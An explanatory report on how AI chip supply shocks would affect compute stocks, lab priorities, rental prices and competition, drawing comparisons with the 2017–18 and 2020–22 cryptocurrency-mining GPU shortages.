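# How hardware supply shocks would affect AI progress and race dynamics

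## What is a hardware supply shock, and what would it hit?

A hardware supply shock is a sudden loss of new AI chips, of chips already installed, or of access to either. AI companies train and run their models on these specialised processors, and much of the field's recent progress has depended on using more of them. Compute is the computing power used to train, study and run AI models, counted in chips, chip-hours or arithmetic operations. The compute used to train frontier language models, the most capable of their day, has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard maintained by the research institute Epoch AI.

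Only a few companies can make AI chips, so a war, an earthquake or a change in one government's trade rules could interrupt the supply for nearly everyone. An interruption would slow some AI work, but it could also push companies and states to compete harder for the remaining chips. Which effect was stronger would depend on which chips were unavailable, for how long, and who held the rest.

### From design to data center

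An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for AI workloads, such as Nvidia's data-center GPUs (graphics processing units) or Google's TPUs (tensor processing units). One package holds logic dies, which do the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply the dies with data. Because chips differ in computing power, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database counts shipments in H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. One Google TPUv7 is about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The unit is based on chip specifications, and real performance can differ.

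Nvidia designs the chips that provide over 60 percent of the world's AI compute, by Epoch AI's count, and Google and Amazon design much of the rest. Nvidia, AMD and other designers depend on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to print the logic dies on silicon wafers. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes this step in detail. TSMC fabricates roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips. Its 3-nanometer lines, which make the newest accelerators, have run near or above full capacity since late 2025, in part because the company has put off maintenance. Customers have booked its 2-nanometer lines through 2028. A new fabrication plant, or fab, takes two to four years to build and sometimes longer. If one line stopped, lines already running above capacity could not replace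 its output.

Three companies make HBM: Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. The memory business had more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s, but repeated gluts bankrupted most of them. CNAS attributes part of the current shortage to the caution this caused among the survivors, which cut investment in 2023 and 2024 while they were losing money. New memory fabs also take years to build. HBM needs three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so making more of it leaves less memory for phones and computers. Epoch AI estimates that HBM made up 63 percent of the component cost of an AI chip by May 2026, up from 52 percent in early 2024.

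Advanced packaging joins the dies and the memory into one accelerator. Nearly every major AI chip goes through TSMC's version of this step, called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), so a disaster at TSMC could halt both chip fabrication and packaging. Packaging capacity has grown a great deal since 2023, but in 2026 analysts still cut their forecast of Google's chip output that year from four million to three million, reportedly because of a CoWoS shortage.

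System builders then mount the accelerators in servers. *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (Martin, 2026), an analysis for the trade magazine CRN, found that delivery times vary widely. One reseller could get certain Supermicro models in about two weeks, while Dell and MSI quoted 12 to 16 weeks, and a director at another firm cited eight to twelve months for business customers. The last stage is the data center itself, and Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale one takes about 2.1 years to build.

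The scarcest input limits the output of the whole chain, and which input is scarcest keeps changing. Epoch AI identifies packaging as the limit on chip production in late 2024 and HBM through 2025. CNAS finds that electric power for data centers was the most common constraint on AI companies in 2024 and 2025, and that chips, both logic and memory, had become the tightest one by 2026. A shock to an input with spare capacity might therefore do little at first, but neither wafers nor memory had spare capacity in 2026.

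### Stock and flow

The stock is all AI chips installed and working, and the flow is the number added per year. A shock to the flow does damage by slowing the stock's growth.

Suppose the stock triples every year. A world with 300 chips today had 100 a year ago, so 200 of the 300, or two thirds, are less than a year old. It expects 900 a year from now and 2,700 the year after. If deliveries stop today, it will still have 300 chips after one year, a third of what it expected, and 300 after two years, a ninth. In general, if the stock grows by a factor *g* each year, a halt of *T* years leaves 1/*g*<sup>*T*</sup> of the expected stock. (This leaves out attrition, the loss of installed chips to failure or retirement. Epoch AI thinks retirements have little effect on the total while shipments grow this fast, though they would count for more once nothing replaced them.)

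AI computing capacity tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Annual growth has since slowed to 2.6-fold, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Epoch AI, November 2026). That figure compares all AI chips sold by the second quarter of 2026 with all those sold by the same quarter of 2025, as the Russian technology site iXBT explains in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). At this growth rate, about 62 percent of the stock is less than a year old. If the supply of new chips halted, the stock would be 38 percent of its expected size after one year and 15 percent after two.

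Milder shocks follow from the same rate. The table gives the stock as a share of what the world would otherwise have had.

| What happens to deliveries | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| They stop | 38% | 15% |
| They stay at the past year's total | 62% | 33% |
| They run at half the planned level | 69% | 57% |

The middle row is easy to underrate because every factory still ships as much as it did the year before. Within two years, though, the world has only a third of the compute that was planned.

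Growth in computing power sales may slow further. The computing power sold per quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some evidence of more slowing, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before sales of Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips. With slower growth, a halt in deliveries would cause a smaller shortfall relative to plan. If the stock of computing power only doubled each year, a year without deliveries would leave half of what people expected.

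Counting raw operations per second also understates how much a halt would reduce capacity for some kinds of work. Li's 4.6-fold figure is for agentic inference, which means running models on long tasks with many steps, where memory and the links between chips matter as much as arithmetic. By that measure, a one-year halt would leave only about 22 percent of the expected capacity. However, Li's figure comes from a model of chip performance, and iXBT reports that when Epoch AI tested one open model on Nvidia's GB300, the measured throughput was about half of what was predicted.

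One buffer against a supply shock is the stock of chips that have been sold but not yet installed. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running if installation took one quarter, or 12 million if it took two. If deliveries had stopped then, the running stock would have kept growing, by about 25% over three months or 67% over six. The buffer may have shrunk since, because the cloud company CoreWeave cut its own installation time from about three months to weeks during 2025.

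### Four kinds of shock

**New chips stop.** A blockade or the loss of a key plant could halt deliveries. The installation backlog would mostly absorb a halt of a few weeks, especially if the plants kept working and shipped their accumulated output afterwards. The effect of a year-long halt would depend heavily on how it ended. If the plants survived and construction of new ones continued, so that deliveries resumed at the level planned for that date, the stock of chips would recover to 76 percent of its expected size one year after the restart and 91 percent after two. If expansion also froze and deliveries resumed at their pre-halt level, the whole growth path would shift back by a year, and the stock would stay at 38 percent of its old path for as long as the old growth rate held. Destruction of the plants would be worse than either, because production could not restart until they were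 rebuilt.

**New chips arrive more slowly or become more expensive.** Something like this is already happening. In August 2026 Nvidia forecast revenue growth of about 70 percent for the following year, and its finance chief said that customers' own forecasts pointed to a doubling. Martin estimates the unmet demand at more than $100 billion, and Nvidia complains most about the memory constraint. Demand caused this shortage, and a supply shock would add to it. If deliveries fell to half of plan and stayed there, the total stock of chips would gradually fall to about half its expected size and stay at that proportion, about nine months behind schedule. If deliveries stopped growing, the gap would widen every year, although the stock would still grow, as Epoch AI also notes about flat spending. A price rise has the same effect on any buyer with a fixed budget, including those who rent chips by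 the hour.

**Installed capacity is destroyed or cut off.** The loss would be immediate, with no backlog to mask it, but probably modest for the world as a whole. The largest known AI data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, holds about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. If the global stock has kept growing 2.6-fold a year from 20 million at the end of 2025, Colossus 2 held about 3 percent of it in November 2026. The 86 sites in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracker together hold an estimated 44 percent of global AI compute.

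A single lab can be far more exposed. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana held around 500,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts Anthropic's total then at about 1.2 million, so a fire or a long power failure at that one campus could have cut off about 40 percent of Anthropic's compute. The company now called SpaceXAI had roughly 90 percent of its compute in two facilities in Memphis.

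The effect of destroying existing chips fades over time if deliveries continue. If a tenth of the world's chips burned tomorrow and deliveries carried on as planned, the shortfall would shrink to about 4 percent of the expected stock within a year and 1.5 percent within two, because new chips would far outnumber the old ones. Chips that lose only their power or network connection work again once it is restored. Destruction is dangerous when deliveries also halt, because no new chips arrive to shrink the shortfall.

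**A government or a supplier withdraws access.** The world's total compute stays the same, but some of it moves to other buyers. In March 2026, when regulatory uncertainty stalled sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, Nvidia moved the TSMC capacity for those chips to its next generation, which American companies had already ordered. This suggests that even a brief withdrawal can have lasting effects, because by the time a government lifts a restriction, the supplier may have promised the production slots to others, and the excluded buyer has to wait behind them.

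Labs that rent hardware face the same risk from their providers. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Some providers are also rivals. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI), which trains competing models. If a provider withdrew its hardware, a long contract would delay the effect, but a lab renting by the hour would lose access at once.

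### What a lab does with its compute

A frontier lab, a company that trains some of the most capable models, uses its compute in three ways. Final training runs produce the models it releases. Experiments test ideas at smaller scale, and most of them never lead to a product. Inference runs the finished models for paying users.

Final training runs use a small share of AI developers' compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, and gave research a larger share in 2024. Most of the 2024 research compute went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. Epoch AI finds the same pattern at other labs.

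This split affects what a shock would hit first. A lab with a million H100-equivalents could run dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship of 2023, at the same time. If it lost a third of its chips, it could still train a large model, but it would have to cut the experiments it uses to decide which model to train, turn customers away, or postpone the next increase in scale. A shock that only stopped new chips from arriving could also reduce research. If a lab uses 50 units of compute for users and 50 for research, and user demand grows by half, serving everyone without new chips would cut research to 25 units, even though the lab's total compute stays the same.

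Labs were already making such choices in 2026, when supply was only tight. CNAS lists the options as stricter usage limits, higher prices, less research, smaller models, or a worse product. Anthropic tightened its limits on Claude during peak hours that March. Each option reduces either current revenue or later progress, and a company that depends on revenue to pay for its next chips may prefer to cut research. More patient investors could push it to protect research instead, so it is hard to predict what a company would cut.

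### Who holds the chips

A few very large firms own most AI compute. Google holds around 25 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, and Meta owned roughly 10 percent at the end of 2025. Together with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, they owned 71 percent at that date, up from 63 percent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's figures. About three quarters of Google's compute comes from its own TPUs, which protects it from problems at Nvidia. The TPUs protect it less from problems in Taiwan, because TSMC also makes the TPUv7 on its crowded 3-nanometer lines.

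The use of AI chips is spread more widely than their ownership. Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025, in H100-equivalents, are 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's frontier lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The ranges are wide, with DeepMind's running from 1.0 to 2.5 million. The medians total about 6.1 million, under 40 percent of the 16 million that were probably running worldwide. The rest did other work, such as choosing posts and ads for people's feeds, generating images, and running smaller developers' models.

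That remainder is a kind of reserve, because a frontier lab cut off from new chips in 2026 could try to outbid those other users for existing ones. The richest labs could bid the most. But the reserve is shrinking. Epoch AI considers a case in which OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20 percent of the world's compute and grow theirs a third faster than the world total grows. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. A lab short of chips would then have few users left to outbid.

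AI compute is also concentrated geographically. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. A halt in deliveries would leave that ratio roughly unchanged, while a loss of data centers in the United States would reduce the compute of the country that has most of it.

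## What did the cryptocurrency mining booms do to the supply of GPUs?

Cryptocurrency miners bought a large share of the world's graphics cards in 2017–18 and again in 2020–22. They used millions of GPUs to mine ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, and the prices of many cards doubled or tripled. Card makers kept shipping throughout, so the shortages came from surges in demand rather than losses of supply. The effect was much the same for gamers and scientists who could not find a card, so the booms are a useful but imperfect precedent for a shortage of AI chips.

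### Why miners bought graphics cards

Until September 2022 Ethereum relied on miners to process its transactions. Their computers raced to solve a puzzle by guessing, and the winner of each round added a block of transactions to the shared ledger and collected a reward in ether. A round took about 13 seconds, according to Wilson (2022), in *GPU Prices and Cryptocurrency Returns*. A miner's chance of winning was its hash rate, the number of guesses its machines made per second, divided by the hash rate of the whole network. Miners commonly joined pools that shared out rewards by hash rate, which gave them a steadier income. Their daily profit was:

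share of network hash rate × blocks per day × block reward × ether price − electricity

Mining is much faster on GPUs than on ordinary processors. Bitcoin miners once used graphics cards but moved to custom chips. Ethereum's mining puzzle suited graphics cards and did not seem to suit custom chips, according to *Crypto-currency impact on Add-in Boards* (Dow, 2017), a release from the market research firm Jon Peddie Research. Ether miners therefore bought the same cards as gamers.

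In 2021, a miner could recover the price of a graphics card within months. On 2 September, Nvidia's RTX 3080, a high-end gaming card, earned about $11.75 a day in ether, by Wilson's figures. It drew 224 watts while mining, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware*, or about 5.4 kilowatt-hours a day. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity cost 54 cents, which left the miner $11.21 a day. At that rate, a card bought at its list price of $699 would pay for itself in 62 days. Few buyers could get one at that price, but even at that summer's average resale price of $1,661, the miner would recover the cost in 148 days.

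This calculation assumes a constant ether price and network hash rate, but neither stayed constant for long. If the ether price halved, the payback time at the resale price would grow from 148 days to 311, and many miners would stop buying cards. Miners who already owned cards would still make money until daily revenue fell below the 54 cents they spent on electricity, a drop of about 95 percent. A fall in the ether price could therefore end the rush for new cards long before it led miners to sell their old ones.

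### The first boom, 2017–18

Graphics cards began to run short in May 2017 as the price of ether rose, and the shortage was worst that winter. Ether went from about $450 to just over $1,200 in a month and a half, according to TechSpot's *Why Building a Gaming PC Right Now Is a Bad Idea* (2018). Tom's Hardware's *The Ethereum Effect* dates its peak of $1,389 to 15 January 2018, the day TechSpot gathered typical asking prices from US online retailers.

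| Card | List price | November 2017 | 15 January 2018 | January price relative to list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD RX 570 | $170 | $250 | $540 | 3.2 times |
| AMD RX 580 (8 GB) | $230 | $310 | $660 | 2.9 times |
| Nvidia GTX 1070 | $380 | $470 | $890 | 2.3 times |
| Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti | $700 | $740 | $1,200 | 1.7 times |
| AMD RX 560 | $100 | $130 | $140 | 1.4 times |

TechSpot also attributes the price increases to more expensive memory, which it expected to add $5 to $20 to the cost of a midrange card, and to a wave of Chinese gamers buying cards to play *PlayerUnknown's Battlegrounds*. But that game ran better on Nvidia's cards, and the steepest increases were on two AMD cards that miners favored. The price of the cheap RX 560, which miners wanted less, rose far less. Miners could also afford to keep bidding. PC Gamer's *Hang onto your graphics cards, as cryptocurrency mining spikes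 GPUs prices* estimated that even at the inflated prices, most cards would pay for themselves in under three months and the worst bargains in four.

Jon Peddie Research estimated that miners bought more than three million cards in 2017, worth $776 million, according to CGW's *JPR on Q4 2017 Add-In Board Market* (2018). Ethereum had boosted card sales since its launch in 2015, by Dow's account, but shipments fell 4.6 percent in the last quarter of 2017, close to the usual seasonal decline, even as prices began their steepest climb. TechSpot's explanation is that it made little sense for the fabs to spend billions of dollars on new capacity for demand that might soon disappear. Even specialists found that demand hard to forecast. In December 2017, Dow expected mining purchases to taper off that quarter, but card prices peaked a month later.

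The shortage also affected scientists. Radio astronomers use GPUs to search many frequencies at once, and a Berkeley team that looks for signals from extraterrestrial civilizations wanted more of them for telescopes in West Virginia and Australia. Engadget (2018) reported that, according to the team's chief scientist, Dan Werthimer, the team had the money but vendors had no cards. The price of the GPUs needed for another radio telescope, HERA, had doubled, according to Futurism's *Mining Crypto Takes So Much Bandwidth*. Researchers could not easily adjust because they had written their grant budgets months or years before, according to PBS. All three articles draw on the same BBC report, so they show that some scientists went without GPUs but not how many.

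Coin prices fell through 2018, and the shortage turned into a surplus. In November Nvidia missed its own revenue forecast, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that "the crypto hangover lasted longer than we expected," according to Fortune (2018). The shortage had added to the surplus because makers of gaming machines had over-ordered to be sure of getting enough cards, SiliconANGLE (2018) reported, and distributors now held too many. To let them clear this stock, Nvidia planned to sell almost no midrange gaming GPUs that quarter.

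Investors had little warning, partly because Nvidia had not told them how much it depended on miners. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2022) found that, for two consecutive quarters of its 2018 fiscal year, which covered most of 2017, Nvidia reported strong growth in gaming revenue without disclosing that mining drove a significant part of it. In a settlement announced in May 2022, Nvidia paid $5.5 million and neither admitted nor denied the findings.

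### The second boom, 2020–22

The price of ether began to climb steeply in October 2020, as Nvidia and AMD released popular new cards. The pandemic had already increased demand from gamers, and a global chip shortage limited production. In 2021 retail prices in Germany reached 304 percent of list price for Nvidia's new cards and 214 percent for AMD's, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA & AMD GPU Prices Up 7% Since August in Germany* (2021).

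Bitpro Consulting estimated that Ethereum miners spent $15 billion on GPUs in about 18 months. Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum Miners Spent $15 Billion on GPUs Alone During Latest Cryptocraze* divides that by an average card price of $1,056 to get about 14.2 million cards. That would be about 19 percent of the 73.55 million desktop cards shipped in the same period, or roughly 10 percent of all graphics chips once laptops are included. The estimate is rough because some miners used laptops or special mining cards, and if miners paid more than the average price, they bought fewer cards.

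Nvidia's own figure was much lower. The company attributed $100 million to $300 million of one quarter's revenue to miners, according to Thubron's *Nvidia says $100-$300 million of Q4 revenue came from crypto miners*. Gaming revenue that quarter was $2.5 billion. The quarter came early in the boom, and Nvidia's revenue excludes what resellers added to the price. Nvidia was also partly guessing. A year later, its finance chief still said the company had "limited visibility" into mining's effect on demand, according to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia’s Q4 FY22 results drive ahead*.

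Wilson's is one of two studies that measured the link between the price of ether and the price of cards. It starts from a simple model in which miners bid for a card until its price equals the value of the ether they expect it to earn. In that model, a 1 percent rise in ether raises a card's price by 1 percent, but only if the marginal buyer, who sets the price, is a miner. Wilson tested this with daily resale prices of four Nvidia cards from June to September 2021. The two that gave miners the most hash rate for their money followed ether, and the other two showed no significant link. A 1 percent rise in ether went with a rise of only 0.22 percent for the RTX 3080 and 0.19 percent for the RTX 3060 Ti, and ether explained less than 8 percent of the RTX 3080's daily price changes. When Wilson extended the data to December, the RTX 3060 Ti's link disappeared and the RTX 3080's fell to 0.15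 percent. Ethereum's planned end to mining was closer by then, which left a new card less time to earn back its price.

Torres-González (2025), in *Analyzing the correlation between the cryptocurrency market and the computational market*, tracked the price of one AMD card, the RX 6700 XT, on Amazon's sites in three countries from April 2021 to April 2022. Ether's price had no significant effect on the card's price on the same day, but over longer periods a lasting 1 percent rise in ether went with a rise in the card's price of about 0.3 percent in the United States and Germany and 0.6 percent in Japan. At the 0.3 percent rate, a doubling of ether would raise card prices by only about 23 percent, far less than the increases of early 2021. Neither study accounts for gaming demand or the wider chip shortage, which probably explain much of the rest of those increases.

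### Nvidia's attempts to separate miners from gamers

Nvidia tried to steer miners away from gaming cards. When it launched the RTX 3060 in February 2021, its software detected Ethereum mining and cut the card's hash rate by about half (Wuebbling 2021, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*). In May Nvidia applied the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards (Wuebbling, *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*). It also launched Cryptocurrency Mining Processor (CMP) cards, which had no display outputs. AMD and Nvidia had also announced mining cards in 2017, but other buyers still could not find GPUs the following winter.

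The mining cards, called CMP, were a poor deal for most miners. The fastest of them, the 90HX, made fewer guesses per second than an RTX 3080 and used 43 percent more power. AnandTech estimated the 90HX would have to cost around $600 to be worth buying. Nvidia sold $550 million of CMP cards in its 2022 fiscal year, but only $24 million of that in the final quarter, according to its *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results*.

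Miners had a strong incentive to defeat the limit on gaming cards, since removing it from an RTX 3080 was worth almost $6 a day at September 2021 earnings. Nvidia accidentally released a driver without the limit, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash announced software that it claimed could fully unlock some of the cards (The Block, *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround*, 2022). Announcing the limit may also have temporarily worsened the shortage. In mid-May 2021 the German site 3DCenter found Nvidia cards selling at three times list price and suggested that miners might have bought up the stock before the limited cards arrived, according to The FPS Review (2021). German prices for Nvidia cards then fell to about 150 percent of list by August, but the price of ether was falling over the same months, so the limit may have contributed little to the drop.

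### The glut of 2022

The second boom was fading months before Ethereum stopped using miners. Ether lost about 70 percent of its value in the first half of 2022. In June, Fortune (2022) quoted a co-chief executive of the card maker ASUS as saying that mining demand was slowly falling and the market was returning to normal. Nvidia (2022) reported gaming revenue of $2.04 billion for the quarter that ended on 31 July, down 44 percent from the previous quarter. The company expected about $1.32 billion in charges, mainly for unsold inventory. Huang blamed economic conditions and did not mention mining, and the available figures are not detailed enough to separate the effects of the two.

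In September 2022, Ethereum replaced miners with participants who put up ether as a deposit, a change called the Merge. This immediately removed the main reason to mine with a GPU, and miners flooded the market with used cards. TechPowerUp credits the crash in coin prices and the Merge, rather than Nvidia's limit, with ending the shortage.

Meanwhile, Nvidia's data-center revenue rose 61 percent from a year earlier to a record $3.81 billion in the quarter to July, and would have been higher without supply-chain disruptions. Nvidia therefore had too many gaming cards while it struggled to deliver enough data-center products.

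### From mining to AI

Some businesses built around mining found new customers in AI. Vast.ai, founded in 2017, runs an online marketplace where GPU owners rent out their hardware, some from their garages. Its customers were mainly cryptocurrency miners before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Its founder told Observer that by October 2024 more than half of the projects on its GPUs were AI-related. CoreWeave began as an Ethereum miner before it moved into cloud computing.

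The cards themselves were harder to reuse. Gaming cards can run small models or generate images, but they have much less memory than data-center accelerators, and most lack the fast links needed to train one large model across thousands of chips. The millions of cards that miners sold could help a student or a small company far more than a frontier lab.

### What carries over to AI chips

Chip supply responded slowly to higher prices in both booms, and it would do so again in an AI shortage because fabs still take years to build. For gamers, miners buying a fifth of desktop cards was like losing a fifth of production. Losing a fifth of AI chips could also raise prices by much more than a fifth, but the booms don't provide a reliable estimate because mining was only one of several causes of higher prices in 2021.

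Over-ordering could also recur. Buyers who expect to receive only part of an order during a shortage have a reason to ask for more than they need, so orders exceed real demand. Some of the $100 billion in unmet demand that Martin estimates for Nvidia may come from over-ordering.

Ethereum paid out about the same amount of ether however many GPUs joined the network, so each new card reduced the earnings of all the others and limited what miners would pay for the next one. AI companies may keep bidding for longer than miners did, because more compute lets them serve more customers or run more experiments. As with miners, though, what a lab gains from extra chips depends partly on how many its rivals have.

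Miners also bought at retail, often a few cards at a time, without long-term contracts that would protect their supply or oblige them to keep paying. Large AI companies commit to hardware years ahead, so a shock would reach them more slowly than it reached gamers in 2021, and it would first hurt buyers without long-term contracts.

The mining booms ended when demand collapsed, but a true supply shock would not end that way. One software update removed Ethereum's need for GPUs, but no single decision could do the same to demand for AI, because its customers are spread across many industries. That demand could still fall sharply if the business disappointed investors, and memory makers' caution after past gluts suggests that suppliers take this risk seriously. In 2022 miners sold the cards they had hoarded, whereas if a fab burned down, the chips it would have made would never exist, so buyers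 could not get them second-hand later.

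## What happens to prices and access when AI computing runs short?

When AI computing runs short, chip rents rise quickly because chipmakers need years to add capacity. Some users pay more, some face usage limits, and others give up. All of this happened in 2026, when the rent for one of Nvidia's newest chips rose about 70 percent in a year. Growing demand caused that shortage, but a loss of supply would affect prices and access through the same market. Rents can also reverse quickly, and by late November 2026 they were falling.

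### Why rents jump

Customers can rent AI chips by the hour at the spot price, or for a year or more at a fixed contract price. Higher prices add few chips in the short run, because owners already keep most of their chips busy and new fabs are slow to build. If supply falls, rents have to rise until some users cut back.

How far it rises depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which use falls when the price rises 1 percent. The simplest model assumes that this elasticity is the same at every price:

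*Q* = *A* × *P*<sup>−*ε*</sup>

Here *Q* is the number of chip-hours that customers want, *P* is the rent per chip-hour, *ε* is the elasticity of demand, and *A* is the overall size of demand. If a shock leaves a share *s* of the supply, the rent settles at *s*<sup>−1/*ε*</sup> times its old level. For example, if the world loses a fifth of its chips and the elasticity is 0.5, the rent rises by 56 percent, since 0.8<sup>−2</sup> is about 1.56. Owners of the remaining chips together earn 25 percent more than all owners did before the shock.

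The last column of the table applies the formula to a year without deliveries. Such a year would leave 38 percent of the expected stock, as calculated in Section 1.

| Elasticity | Rent after losing 20% of supply | Owners' income after that loss | Rent after a year without deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +56% | +25% | 6.8 times |
| 1 | +25% | unchanged | 2.6 times |
| 2 | +12% | −11% | 1.6 times |

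The full-year figures are much less reliable. Many buyers would run out of money long before rents reached seven times the usual level, so demand would probably become more elastic as prices rose.

A supply shock raises the spot price more when many chips are on long contracts. Suppose 60 of every 100 chips are on fixed contracts and 10 of the other 40 disappear. The spot market loses a quarter of its chips, so with a demand elasticity of 0.5, the spot rent rises 78 percent. If the whole market had shared the loss, the rent would have risen only 23 percent. Contract holders could narrow this gap by subletting chips that others need more, but few wanted to in early 2026. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of GPU and that customers who had some would not give it up even after prices rose.

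### How strongly do buyers respond to price?

The elasticity of demand for AI chips is uncertain. The closest evidence is on tokens, the small chunks of text that AI companies count to measure use. Between October and November 2026, the average price of paid tokens fell 39 percent and use rose 79 percent, so spending rose 8 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). If the lower price caused all the extra use, the elasticity of demand for tokens was about 1.2.

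*First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that spending on tokens by business customers of Ramp, a corporate card company, rose 1.5 percent across August and September and 1.65 percent in October, while prices fell and the number of tokens kept growing. Nearly flat spending at falling prices implies a price elasticity of demand close to 1.

Both figures probably overstate how much customers respond to price, because AI use was growing anyway. The average price can also fall because customers switch to cheaper models. The two sources differ on October, when spending grew 40 percent according to EconoTimes.

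Demand for chips is probably less sensitive to price than demand for tokens, because chip rent is only part of the price of a token. If rent is half the token price, a 10 percent increase in rent raises the token price by about 5 percent, and with a token elasticity of 1, customers buy about 5 percent fewer tokens. If AI companies then need 5 percent fewer chips, the elasticity for chips is 0.5. It would be higher if companies also responded to higher rents by getting more tokens out of each chip.

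A computing shortage may not raise the prices users pay. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that token prices fell nearly 60 percent between May and mid-November 2026, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). Chip rents rose over most of the same period. Newer hardware and better software probably more than offset the higher rents by letting companies produce more tokens per chip-hour. A moderate supply shock might therefore slow the fall in token prices without reversing it.

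### The shortage of 2023

The first AI chip shortage followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Advanced packaging capacity limited production in 2023, according to CNAS, and rental prices for Nvidia's H100 chips rose to $8 or more an hour, according to the investment firm Activant Capital. The high prices attracted neoclouds, newer cloud companies that specialize in GPUs. They charged more than the large cloud providers but could deliver chips at short notice, and Nvidia allocated them part of its supply.

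The shortage eased as TSMC expanded its packaging lines. Renting a B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, cost about $3.20 an hour by early 2025 and fell to $2.80 later that year, according to Financial Times figures in TrendForce's *Why GPU Rental Prices Keep Falling*. Computing hardware normally gets cheaper like this as better chips arrive.

### The shortage of 2026

In 2026 the pattern reversed. The rent for a B300, the most advanced Blackwell chip, rose from $4.55 an hour in November 2025 to $7.72 at the end of October 2026. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reports these prices from an index by the startup Liquid Compute.

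Older chips became more expensive too. CNAS found that by May the H100 cost more to rent than it had several years earlier, although that comparison probably leaves out the $8 peak of 2023. In July, Amazon's cloud business raised the price of reserving its most powerful Nvidia machines by 20 percent, according to the newsletter ARPU. B200 rents were 48 percent higher in late November than in late August, despite a fall during November, according to *AI*, a newsletter post on the chip rental market (Parekh 2026).

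All this happened while supply was growing fast. If the stock of chips grew about 2.6-fold while the B300's rent rose 70 percent, the formula above implies that demand at an unchanged price grew 3.4-fold at an elasticity of 0.5, or 4.4-fold at an elasticity of 1. For buyers, the effect on rents was like losing 23 percent of all chips under steady demand at the lower elasticity, or 41 percent at the higher one. These figures are rough because they rely on the rent of only one type of chip.

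Contract prices followed spot prices with a delay. Customers who had signed multiyear rentals of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, kept their old rates until the contracts ended. According to Observer, Kress said they agreed to pay up to twice as much when they renewed.

Contracts also grew longer. Chip rents in India rose 20 to 70 percent in a year, which pushed growing startups to sign three-year commitments or buy chips outright, according to Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze*. A long contract protects a customer from the next price rise, but it takes chips out of the spot market, leaving fewer for everyone else. The customer may also end up paying for chips it no longer needs, as some did by the end of the year.

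Memory prices rose even more than rents. CNAS reports that prices for some types of DRAM, the standard working memory in computers, rose more than 600 percent in 2025, and flash storage prices rose more than 300 percent. AI now accounts for most of the demand for DRAM. Analysts expected the shortage to shrink the global PC market by 11 percent and the smartphone market by 13 percent in 2026.

AI companies had been expanding partly by outbidding phone makers for production. This eases a shortage of AI chips at first, but only while other industries still have production to give up. By 2026, demand from AI companies was approaching the total capacity of some TSMC lines. The chief executive of SK Hynix said the memory shortage could last until 2030.

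### Rationing customers

High prices alone did not bring demand in line with supply. In November 2025 TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said that customers wanted about three times what the company could produce. Nvidia and Broadcom, which helps design Google's chips, reportedly asked TSMC for more capacity and did not get it. TSMC was also reserving capacity for customers with a long record of steady orders, such as Apple, even when they paid less. In a sudden shock, a chip designer's access to capacity might therefore depend as much on its history with TSMC as on its budget.

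AI companies also rationed their own customers. Anthropic tightened its limits on Claude during peak hours, as described in Section 1. About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by use, according to Freedom Bunker. Anthropic could reduce their use by raising prices. Subscribers who pay a flat fee have no reason to use less when chips are scarce, so companies have to set limits. Peak-hour limits also shift some work to quieter hours, so the same chips can serve more people.

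During a severe shortage, companies could move a lot of work that is not urgent to nights and weekends. In the third quarter of 2026, Sunday accounted for only 6.3 percent of the tokens that businesses on Ramp used each week, less than half of an even daily share. Some labs may already use those hours for research, which would reduce the gain.

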